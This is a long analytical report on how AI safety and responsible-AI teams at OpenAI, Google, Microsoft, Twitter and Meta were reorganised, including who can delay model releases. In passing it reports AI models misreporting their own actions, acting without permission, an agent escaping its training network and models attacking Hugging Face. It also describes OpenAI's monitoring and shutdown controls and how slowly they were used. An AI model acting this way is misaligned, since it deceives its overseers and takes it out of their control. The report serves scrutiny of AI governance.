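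Critics of the 2026 merger reply that a safety team inside research is less independent, and so has less leverage to delay or block a product (The Next Web, *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*). If Jain's staff think a model needs another month of work, they have to persuade an executive who is also responsible for research. If she disagrees, the chief executive may never hear the objection, whereas a separate head of safety could take it to him directly.

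The two arguments apply to different stages of a model's development. Testers who find early in training that a model lies about tasks it has failed can ask the researchers to change the training, which is easier when they work on the same team. If they find it a week before launch, somebody has to ask for a delay, and it helps if that person doesn't work for the people who want to ship. A company could have both by placing specialists in the research teams and giving final approval to someone outside them. Chen's case for early involvement is persuasive, but it's no reason to give up a separate check before launch.

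He also treats the faster pace as something safety staff must adapt to, whereas a strong safety team might question it. Zeff noted that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 that same week, while acknowledging that it showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models.

Superalignment's history gives some support to both sides. It was a separate team led by a co-founder, and managers still refused its requests, so being separate doesn't guarantee influence. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member with enough standing to win arguments over computing power, and that the team had nobody to replace him. On the other hand, the vice president of research delivered the refusals, which is what critics of the merger would expect when research managers control the budget. Glaese's background in alignment may make her a better advocate than a manager who had only built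 products. But her successor may not share that background, and OpenAI's safety leaders change often.

### The Preparedness dispute

Preparedness, which OpenAI set up in late 2023, was the team closest to release decisions. It tested models for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, before the public could use them. Its first head, the MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, led it until July 2024. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI moved him to research on reasoning and called this a "bigger role", although it looked less prominent to her. A former senior employee later told Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter, that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

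His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025 to work on healthcare applications, describing himself as an intern. A spokesperson then told Obsolete that several teams shared the preparedness work and that the Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee, had taken charge of governance. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness. About five months later, he moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

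The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after its models had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". Engadget and The Next Web had both repeated the story. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for inaccurate information and said it understood that the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Next Web added the denial above its original article and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

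The two accounts overlap more than the headlines suggest:

| Accepted by both sides | Contested or unknown |
|---|---|
| Separate senior leaders are responsible for separate risks | Whether those leaders and their staff still form one team |
| OpenAI still does preparedness work | Whether anything changed in July apart from the head |
| | Whether Scandinaro has a successor |

Part of the dispute is over the word "disbanded", and the history doesn't settle it. OpenAI had said in April 2025, more than a year before the supposed closure, that several teams shared the work. But it later recruited a head of Preparedness, so presumably there was still a team to lead. Brockman's comments are also hard to reconcile with the idea that only one job changed. According to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, which drew on the Financial Times, he defended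 the restructuring as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

The Next Web argued that no single team now sees all the risks together, which may be the practical difference. Jain might, since all the risk leaders report to her, but she also runs the rest of safety systems. The Hugging Face attack involved both hacking and a loss of control over AI agents, and separate specialists could each find their own part of such a problem tolerable. Unless OpenAI has appointed a successor to Scandinaro without announcing it, nobody below Jain is responsible for combining the specialists' findings.

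### Staff, computing power and authority

The best evidence that OpenAI's safety staff shrank is from 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit that April, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety at the company and about 16 were left by August. He described "people sort of individually giving up" rather than a coordinated walkout. His figures are one former employee's estimate and exclude people who worked on the safety of current products, but they are plausible because Goldman could name many of those who had left. In the statement she published, OpenAI expressed pride in its safety record and did not dispute the numbers.

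There is no good evidence of a second fall on that scale. The 2025 headcount of the field used a different definition, so comparing its figure for OpenAI with Kokotajlo's 16 can't establish a trend. Some of the people who left continued the work elsewhere. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, both went to OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

OpenAI's safety teams have clearly lost continuity. Preparedness had three heads in under three years, and Jain is the third person to run safety systems since 2024. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group, left in July 2026, and that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August after less than a year. The chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer also left that month, so the turnover wasn't limited to safety. It may still do more harm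 there, because newcomers have to learn which earlier warnings turned out to matter. David Robinson, who resigned in October, wrote that after three and a half years he was one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

The claim that OpenAI withheld computing power from Superalignment during the team's ten months is well supported. Six anonymous sources agree with a named team leader, and OpenAI has offered no figures in reply. There is very little evidence about the years since. OpenAI has given $7.5 million to the UK AISI's Alignment Project, about as much as the whole company spent every two hours in 2025. In announcing the grant, OpenAI said that frontier labs are uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs advanced models and significant computing power. That is a good argument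 for doing such research in-house, and it makes OpenAI's refusals to provide computing power in 2023 and 2024 harder to excuse.

The list of closed teams is most misleading about how much authority was lost. The public descriptions of Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment mention no power over launches, so closing these teams removed researchers and internal critics but no veto. Preparedness had more influence because its test results fed into release decisions, though the company's leaders made those decisions. The 2026 changes therefore affected who takes a warning to the company's leaders and how many managers it has to pass through first.

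OpenAI delayed one model in August and shelved another in September, after the safety teams had moved under Glaese. That counts against the claim that the merger left the teams powerless. But The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said who made the August decision. The delay would support Chen's argument much more if Jain's staff asked for it and got it than if executives imposed it after a public embarrassment.

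## Who can delay a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's leaders decide whether to launch a model. A committee of senior staff advises them, and the board can overrule them. The rules come from the Preparedness Framework and *Managing frontier AI risk*. The framework's April 2025 version was still in use when OpenAI assessed its Astra model in September 2026. The second document, from November 2026, describes how the company handles a model during research, internal use and public release.

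### From training run to launch

A model and the safeguards around it must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese summary of the November document. During research, the model trains without an internet connection. Before employees can use it in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get round security restrictions, and replays records of past programming jobs to see how it behaves. The employees' version can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code.

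Using a model internally also tests it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures that appeared only after some staff had started using a model built for long tasks. OpenAI cut off access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

Before a public launch, OpenAI runs more tests, including automated attacks on the safeguards, and brings in outside evaluators for its most capable models. The Preparedness Framework adds formal steps for three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of them needs adequate safeguards before launch, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

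Staff write one report on what the model can do and another on the safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group reads both, judges how much risk remains and, according to OpenAI, advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The chief executive, or someone they designate, accepts or rejects the advice. In an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said that the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees these decisions, could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. Agreements with two state attorneys general later reinforced this power.

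| Who | Part in a launch | Power to delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Test the model and write the reports | None of their own |
| Safety Advisory Group | Reviews the reports | Can recommend a delay |
| Chief executive or delegate | Makes the decision | Full |
| Safety and Security Committee | Oversees the decision | Can hold a release until concerns are resolved |
| Outside evaluators | Test the most capable models | None |

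OpenAI's staff have more power over a model in training than over its launch. Under rules OpenAI set out in August 2026, a serious alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI has also built a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

People may take much longer than 35 seconds to give that order. On 20 September, an agent in training used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but that staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. If the 30-minute rule applied to that alert, they missed the deadline by about two hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable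 models until 1 October.

### If a rival releases a risky model

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

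There is a reasonable argument for this. Suppose a rival's model will help anyone plan a cyberattack, while OpenAI's refuses 95 per cent of such requests. Attackers can use the rival's model, so OpenAI's refusals prevent less harm than before but still inconvenience legitimate security researchers.

But the argument only works for misuse. If OpenAI's own agents might break out of its systems, a rival's reckless launch doesn't make them safer. The last condition is also weak. If the rival refuses 40 per cent of dangerous requests, OpenAI could cut its own refusal rate from 95 per cent to 50 and still be more protective. The requirement to check overall risk might prevent such a cut, though OpenAI does that check itself.

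*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) linked the clause to commercial pressure to release models quickly. The same revision narrowed the framework's scope. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk.

### Months of testing, then days

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its launch in 2023. Some had less than a week with o3, a later reasoning model. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the work.

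OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems at the time, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation is a fair answer for tests that already exist, since a computer might take an afternoon to put a thousand standard questions about pathogens to a model, while a team might take weeks by hand. It is a weaker answer for dangers that nobody has thought to test for, which the extra months with GPT-4 seem to have revealed. The failures that OpenAI's staff ran into in July 2026 were of this kind.

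The Financial Times also raised the concern that OpenAI sometimes tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released. OpenAI said the versions were essentially the same. The UK AISI, a government tester, had a similar problem a year later when it was unable to verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified, high-severity way of tricking the model into helping with hacking. That may well be true, but the AISI, which had the expertise to check, could not do so before the release.

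When David Robinson resigned in October 2026, he complained about hurried launches in an essay for The Atlantic. OpenAI's release dates support his claim about the pace. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that in September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and then two more models, Sol and Luna, and was preparing another for October. These dates don't establish that any particular test was too short, and OpenAI hasn't published how long testers had with each model.

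### What OpenAI held back in 2026

OpenAI also delayed or stopped work at least seven times between June and October 2026.

| Date | What OpenAI held back | Reason | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | General release of GPT-5.6 | Government request | Until July |
| July | Staff access to a model for long tasks | Failures in internal use | Until OpenAI had new tests and monitoring |
| By August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Hugging Face incident and early results from Astra | Two weeks |
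| By August | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Same | Still on hold on 18 August |
| August | Work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | Possible "Critical" hacking ability | Varied; launch in September |
| September | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | An agent reached the internet | 11 days |
| September | GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Cancelled |

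The government request is the clearest case of outside influence. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, reported that the request followed an executive order asking some AI companies to voluntarily submit new models for review. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, although no law required it to.

OpenAI announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, so it is well documented. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security rules had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It moved safety and alignment research to the more secure systems first so that this research could restart before other work.

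OpenAI's own rules seem to have prompted the hold on Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* and described the safeguards for release. The model was on sale before the end of the month.

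This is good evidence that the framework can change what OpenAI does, even when that requires a real sacrifice. But OpenAI mentioned neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the board committee in its two August announcements, so outsiders can't tell whether either body asked for the pause, approved it or heard about it afterwards.

Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped it after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it was less honest about which actions it had taken and more likely to push ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

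Here the tests found a problem before the public had the model, staff reported it, and the company gave up a launch.

OpenAI lost fairly little by giving up this launch, however. It had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks before, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, arrived in November. The faults were also bad for business, since few customers want an agent that misreports its own work. The decision is therefore a poor guide to how OpenAI would treat a danger that only specialists can see.

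### Erotica and advertising

The framework covers severe harms, so an employee who objects to an ordinary product decision can make little use of it. Two such disputes became public in February 2026.

Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president in charge of product policy, opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI fired her in January on the grounds of sex discrimination against a male colleague. Beiermeister called the allegation false, and OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Without the evidence behind the allegation, an outsider can't tell which side is right, though it is natural to suspect a connection because of the timing.

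Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, resigned as OpenAI began to test advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in an essay for the New York Times. She worried that people had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs, and that a company paid by advertisers would face growing pressure to exploit that information, though she did not think advertising was wrong in itself. Hers is the more useful case because nobody disputes why she left. She thought resigning and writing in a newspaper would achieve more than staying, on a question where no safety committee had an obvious role.

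### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni the same week it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI told the Journal that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It repeated the accusation in a public statement on 9 October, after they published a letter about their dismissal.

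Korbak, Wang and Balesni had all worked on the safeguards that OpenAI was promoting that autumn. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says that Wang had co-led the company's programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Korbak and Balesni had studied whether people can keep track of what models are doing by reading the models' written reasoning. On 28 September, three days before the dismissals became public, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

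The dispute is at least partly about METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was METR's technical contact. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter says Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. They also denied being the source of a leak to The Information.

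OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It didn't say publicly what information the three had mishandled.

Both accounts could be largely true. A contact authorised to answer METR's questions can still send it a file he had no permission to share. An AI company also has good reasons to protect some information, such as details of an unfixed security flaw. But OpenAI has asked the public to accept a serious accusation without describing the conduct, and the three have given a specific account that it could rebut without revealing the secrets. For instance, it could say whether a written rule covered what they did and whether they had received a warning.

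The letter is addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. Korbak and colleagues argue that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to do what had been normal, and that staff are now "left guessing where the line is". They have an interest in saying so, but the effect they describe is plausible. Suppose an outside investigator asks whether the monitoring records for a training run are complete, and an engineer knows of a six-hour gap. In August the engineer might have mentioned it on a call, but in October might first ask a manager, who asks a lawyer. The investigator may then finish the report without learning of the gap, even though nobody has lied or blocked the investigation.

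OpenAI kept working with METR. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first outside groups to examine OpenAI's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo. So OpenAI evidently does not object to outside reviewers in principle, though it may want to control how information reaches them. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised.

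### Holding back models and dismissing staff

The shelved model and the dismissals don't settle whether OpenAI takes safety seriously. A company that cared a great deal about safety and was strict about confidentiality might have done both, but so might a company that delayed models when delay did it little harm and disliked outsiders knowing too much.

With GPT-6.1 Astra, bad news from testers reached the people who decide on launches and changed their minds, whereas Korbak says his dismissal was about staff sharing information with an outside investigator. OpenAI could keep listening to its testers while restricting what staff tell outsiders. Many companies do this, and in some industries it matters less because a regulator has a legal right to the data. A drug company can forbid its scientists to talk to outsiders, but it still has to give the regulator its trial results. METR has no such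 right at OpenAI, so it depends on the access that leaders grant and on employees who feel free to explain what they know.

Staff could also become afraid to raise concerns internally. Someone has to interpret the test results and argue that a rise in deception is serious enough to cancel a launch. If staff conclude that objecting is dangerous for them, they may argue less, and the company will cancel fewer launches. Outsiders couldn't tell whether this was the reason for the drop or the models had become safer.

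This makes the number of delayed models a less reliable measure after October 2026. Better evidence would be a written rule on what staff may tell evaluators, or a case in which employees keep their jobs after helping METR with a published finding that OpenAI's leaders dispute.

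## Responsible-AI teams at Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Meta

Google, Twitter, Microsoft and Meta were reorganising their responsible-AI teams years before OpenAI closed its first safety team. In most cases, the company kept people working on responsible AI after the original team lost its leaders or disappeared.

| Team | Size | What came after |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Ethical AI (2020–21) | Two leaders dismissed | A larger centre for responsible AI, with a plan for 200 staff |
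| Meta, Responsible Innovation (2022) | About two dozen | Meta said most would do similar work elsewhere |
| Twitter, machine learning ethics (2022) | Fewer than 20 | One person kept a job |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society (2023) | About 30 in 2020, seven at the end | A central office and staff in product teams |
| Meta, Responsible AI (2023) | Unclear | Most staff joined the generative AI product group |

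### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 they and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including the energy the models use, the prejudices they pick up from their training text, and readers' tendency to mistake fluent writing for understanding. Google's managers asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She set conditions for staying and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google couldn't meet them. In December, Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored too much relevant work, though an academic conference later published it.

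Mitchell then used a script to search her work email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and fired her the next month for moving confidential files out of the company. OpenAI also cited the handling of sensitive information when it dismissed three safety researchers in 2026. People who collect evidence against their employer often break a rule about documents, so such an accusation can be true and still give the employer a convenient reason to fire them.

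The day before it dismissed Mitchell, Google put its responsible-AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) calls this an attempt to stabilise the teams, and *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team* describes Croak's new group as a centre of expertise. That May she announced a plan to double its staff to 200.

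Google had more people working on AI ethics than before the dispute. But Gebru and her managers had disagreed over whether Google's own researchers could publish criticism of a technology the company planned to build into its products, and hiring more people doesn't settle that. Google would learn less about the subject from 200 researchers who all avoid it than from a handful who don't. Any company reviews what its staff publish, but an ethics team is more useful if the review doesn't favour good news. Google had also dissolved an outside advisory council in 2019, days after announcing it.

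### Twitter and Microsoft during the layoffs

Twitter's team, led by Rumman Chowdhury, published criticism of Twitter's own software. In 2021 it tested the program that cropped photographs in users' feeds and found that the crops favoured white faces over black ones and women over men, each by a few percentage points. Twitter then stopped most automatic cropping, so the team had some influence over the product as well as freedom to publish.

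Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and dismissed about half of its 7,500 employees a week later. According to press reports, only one member of Chowdhury's team kept a job. Musk was cutting almost everything, so the layoffs alone don't prove hostility to AI ethics, but the team lost over 90 per cent of its staff, compared with about 50 per cent across the company. This is the clearest case of defunding among those covered here.

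Microsoft's case is harder to judge. Its Ethics and Society team helped product designers apply AI principles that a separate Office of Responsible AI wrote. Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had closed the team as part of 10,000 layoffs. A reorganisation the previous October had already moved most of its members to other groups. In a recording of a meeting about that change, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told staff that the chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers "at a very high speed". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he said he couldn't, because the pressures remained.

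Former team members said that product teams often couldn't see how to apply the central office's principles. The team had warned that an image generator for Bing, Microsoft's search engine, could hurt artists by imitating their styles, and had suggested blocking the names of living artists. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft began testing the tool with the public without blocking the names. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch in response to the team's concerns.

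Microsoft responded that its responsible-AI work as a whole had grown. In May 2023, two months after the closure, it said that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time. For the others, it was a core part of their jobs in areas such as engineering, policy, research and sales. In 2024 Microsoft put the total at more than 400, over half of them full-time.

Those figures refute the claim that Microsoft abandoned AI ethics in 2023. The seven people it laid off were 2 per cent of the larger total of 400. But that total counts a sales manager with some responsible-AI duties the same as a full-time tester, and it doesn't show how many of the 400 can make a product team change its design. The 30 people in the original team equal nearly a quarter of the 129 full-time staff, a much more significant share, although many of them may have continued the work elsewhere in the company.

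### Meta automates its reviews

Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most members joined the group that builds generative AI products, and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in responsible development and that the staff would still support it across the company. It had made a similar promise when it closed its Responsible Innovation team the year before. After these moves, the specialists worked for managers whose main job was to ship products, though neither move was necessarily a cut.

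Meta next changed how it approves products. For years, specialists had reviewed new features for risks to privacy and young users and for the risk of spreading harmful content, and a feature couldn't launch until they approved it. In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of these risk assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and the conditions for launch. The team itself then confirms that it has met those conditions.

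Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still examine novel or complex ones, and that it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme. But NPR's documents show that Meta was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, former director of the Responsible Innovation team, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that their employer doesn't judge them mainly on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

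Automation frees specialists from reviewing trivial changes, such as moving a button, so they can spend more time on riskier ones, such as a chatbot for teenagers. Its weak point is how it sorts the requests. Suppose Meta makes 1,000 changes in a month and software approves 900 of them. If the software wrongly treats 2 per cent of those 900 as harmless, 18 risky changes reach users without a specialist's review. The questionnaire is especially likely to miss new kinds of risk, as are OpenAI's automated tests.

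In October 2025 Meta laid off staff in its risk organisation, more than 100 of them according to the New York Times, and told employees that automated checks were replacing much of the manual work. The company said it made the cuts because the programme had matured and it wanted to innovate faster. Meta cannot abolish all of its reviews, because a 2019 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission requires the company to review new products for privacy risks. The settlement does not require it to review whether a feature spreads misinformation. NPR reported that decisions about products for European Union users would stay with Meta's Irish headquarters.

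### How ethics staff lose influence

Interviews with ethics staff help explain how a team can keep its budget and still change very little. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues spoke to about two dozen people, mostly technology company employees who worked on responsible AI. The paper calls them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had little formal power and had to win support for their work person by person.

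One of the main difficulties for responsible-AI teams was that product teams consulted them late, because technology companies organise work around launches. Once a product team has promised a date, a specialist who finds that a speech recogniser fails on a regional accent can recommend a warning label, but collecting new recordings and retraining would mean missing the launch. Raising the problem six months earlier might have delayed the work by only a few days.

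Ethics staff also lack metrics that their companies value. A product manager may have a target of 3 per cent more daily users, and a two-week delay clearly makes that harder to reach. The benefit of the delay is often a harm that doesn't happen, which no dashboard records. Rakova, Yang and colleagues had found the same problem in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), based on interviews with 26 practitioners at 19 organisations. Chowdhury, who later headed Twitter's team, co-wrote the paper. Companies often acted only after bad publicity or outside pressure, and they seldom rewarded staff for preventing trouble. However, the interviews in *Minimum Viable Ethics* showed that measurement alone does not solve the problem.

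Frequent reorganisations weaken these teams further, according to Ali and colleagues. Staff without authority depend on knowing which engineer will take a concern seriously and which manager can move a deadline. A reorganisation can suddenly destroy those relationships even if nobody loses their job, so the harm doesn't appear in headcount figures.

If a company has no routine way to stop a launch, an employee who tries to stop one takes a personal risk, because colleagues may remember who it was. Ali and colleagues found that this risk fell most heavily on people from marginalised backgrounds, who were often the ones raising the issues. In *It's About Power* (2023), Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and others in the industry and interviewed 21. They found that people whose visas or finances depended on the job were less able to act on their ethical concerns. Gebru's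 case was an unusually public example of what many interviewees feared.

The interviews in these studies can't establish that ethics staff have less influence than other specialists. People frustrated with their employers may be more eager to talk to researchers, and product designers and security engineers also complain that colleagues consult them too late. The interviews do help in deciding what to check after a reorganisation, such as whether the team still sees products early and has kept its contacts among the engineers.

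### Google's 2026 transfer

In August 2026, Google told staff it was moving the AI responsibility unit of DeepMind, the lab that builds its Gemini models, into global affairs, the division that runs Google's lobbying and public policy. Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported the move after seeing an internal email, according to *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026). The unit, which has about 90 people, tests whether Google's models could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically. Other companies give some of this work to a safety team. The unit is three times the size of DeepMind's technical safety group in the 2025 headcount, though that count probably missed some people.

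The transfer was part of a wider reorganisation, which DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates to early September. A few weeks earlier, on 5 August, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis had stepped down as chief executive and become chair, as Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and now reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Kavukcuoglu told staff that DeepMind's mission to build AI responsibly would not change and that the lab must work with "absolute intention and velocity".

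Google was in a hurry because Gemini had fallen behind. The company had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June and still hadn't released it in August. Cai (2026), in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, reported that co-founder Sergey Brin had urged hundreds of DeepMind employees in April to move faster, and that people familiar with the reorganisation tied it to Google's wish to regain the lead. The day after the leadership change, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that several "nontechnical" teams would leave DeepMind for the corporate side of Google. Cai doesn't name the teams, so it is unclear whether they include the responsibility unit, whose staff test models for weapons risks and would be oddly described as nontechnical.

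Safety checks don't seem to have caused the delay Google was trying to fix. Cai's sources said internal tests had shown the model trailing its rivals in areas such as coding. Engineers in Nolan (2026), *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, blamed managers for not giving coding enough priority the year before. So the link between the transfer and the push for speed is circumstantial. Google may have moved the responsibility unit because it wanted DeepMind to concentrate on Gemini, rather than because the unit's tests were slowing releases.

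Staff told managers that the move would make them less independent and less able to see what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, and Google turned them down. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds a concern that the unit would get worse at detecting threats. Google answered that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products.

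In April 2024, Google had given the opposite reason for moving responsible-AI teams. Pichai wrote in *Building for our AI future* that Google was transferring them from its research division to DeepMind so that they would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google moved other responsibility staff to its central trust and safety team at the same time, so it has never kept all such work in the lab. Still, if being near the models was valuable in 2024, Google needs to explain how the unit will get the same access from another division. OpenAI made Pichai's 2024 argument when it merged safety into research in July 2026, weeks before Google moved its staff the other way.

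Testers' access to models often depends on informal contact. A tester in DeepMind might hear over lunch that a half-trained model has become unusually good at chemistry and ask to try it that afternoon. A tester in global affairs might not hear about it until the finished model arrives for review, which is the late involvement that Ali and colleagues describe. A written right to test models during training would solve much of this problem. Google (2026) states that experts review its AI launches against its responsibility standards, but a review before launch comes too late to replace early access.

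The move's effect on independence is more complicated than its effect on access, because the unit wasn't fully independent before. In DeepMind, it worked under the people responsible for delivering Gemini, the same arrangement that critics of OpenAI's merger object to. The testers are now outside the lab and no longer answer to Kavukcuoglu, who has the final say on DeepMind's major decisions. A dispute between two divisions might also reach Pichai sooner than one inside the lab would.

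Global affairs also has a conflict of interest. Its lobbyists try to persuade governments that Google is managing its models well and doesn't need stricter rules. A finding that a new Gemini model gives useful advice on nerve agents would be awkward for them, and their division now employs the people who would find it. Google already had a credibility problem. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that 60 lawmakers had accused DeepMind of breaking safety commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro's late safety report. A safety or audit division reporting directly to the chief executive would have avoided both conflicts. On balance the staff's worries look justified, but they are predictions, and the unit could disprove them by publishing unwelcome results before a launch.

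Google may have sidelined the unit, but nothing in these accounts suggests that it cut the unit's jobs or budget. Meta's breakup of its Responsible AI team was similar. Google's spokesperson told Nolan that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and its research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. That may protect the researchers who remain at DeepMind, but it does little for the unit that has left.

DeepMind staff had already struggled to influence Google's decisions. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, and more than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's safety team, tried for months to change the company's position from inside and sought Dean's help. He resigned in June, citing the deal as the trigger.

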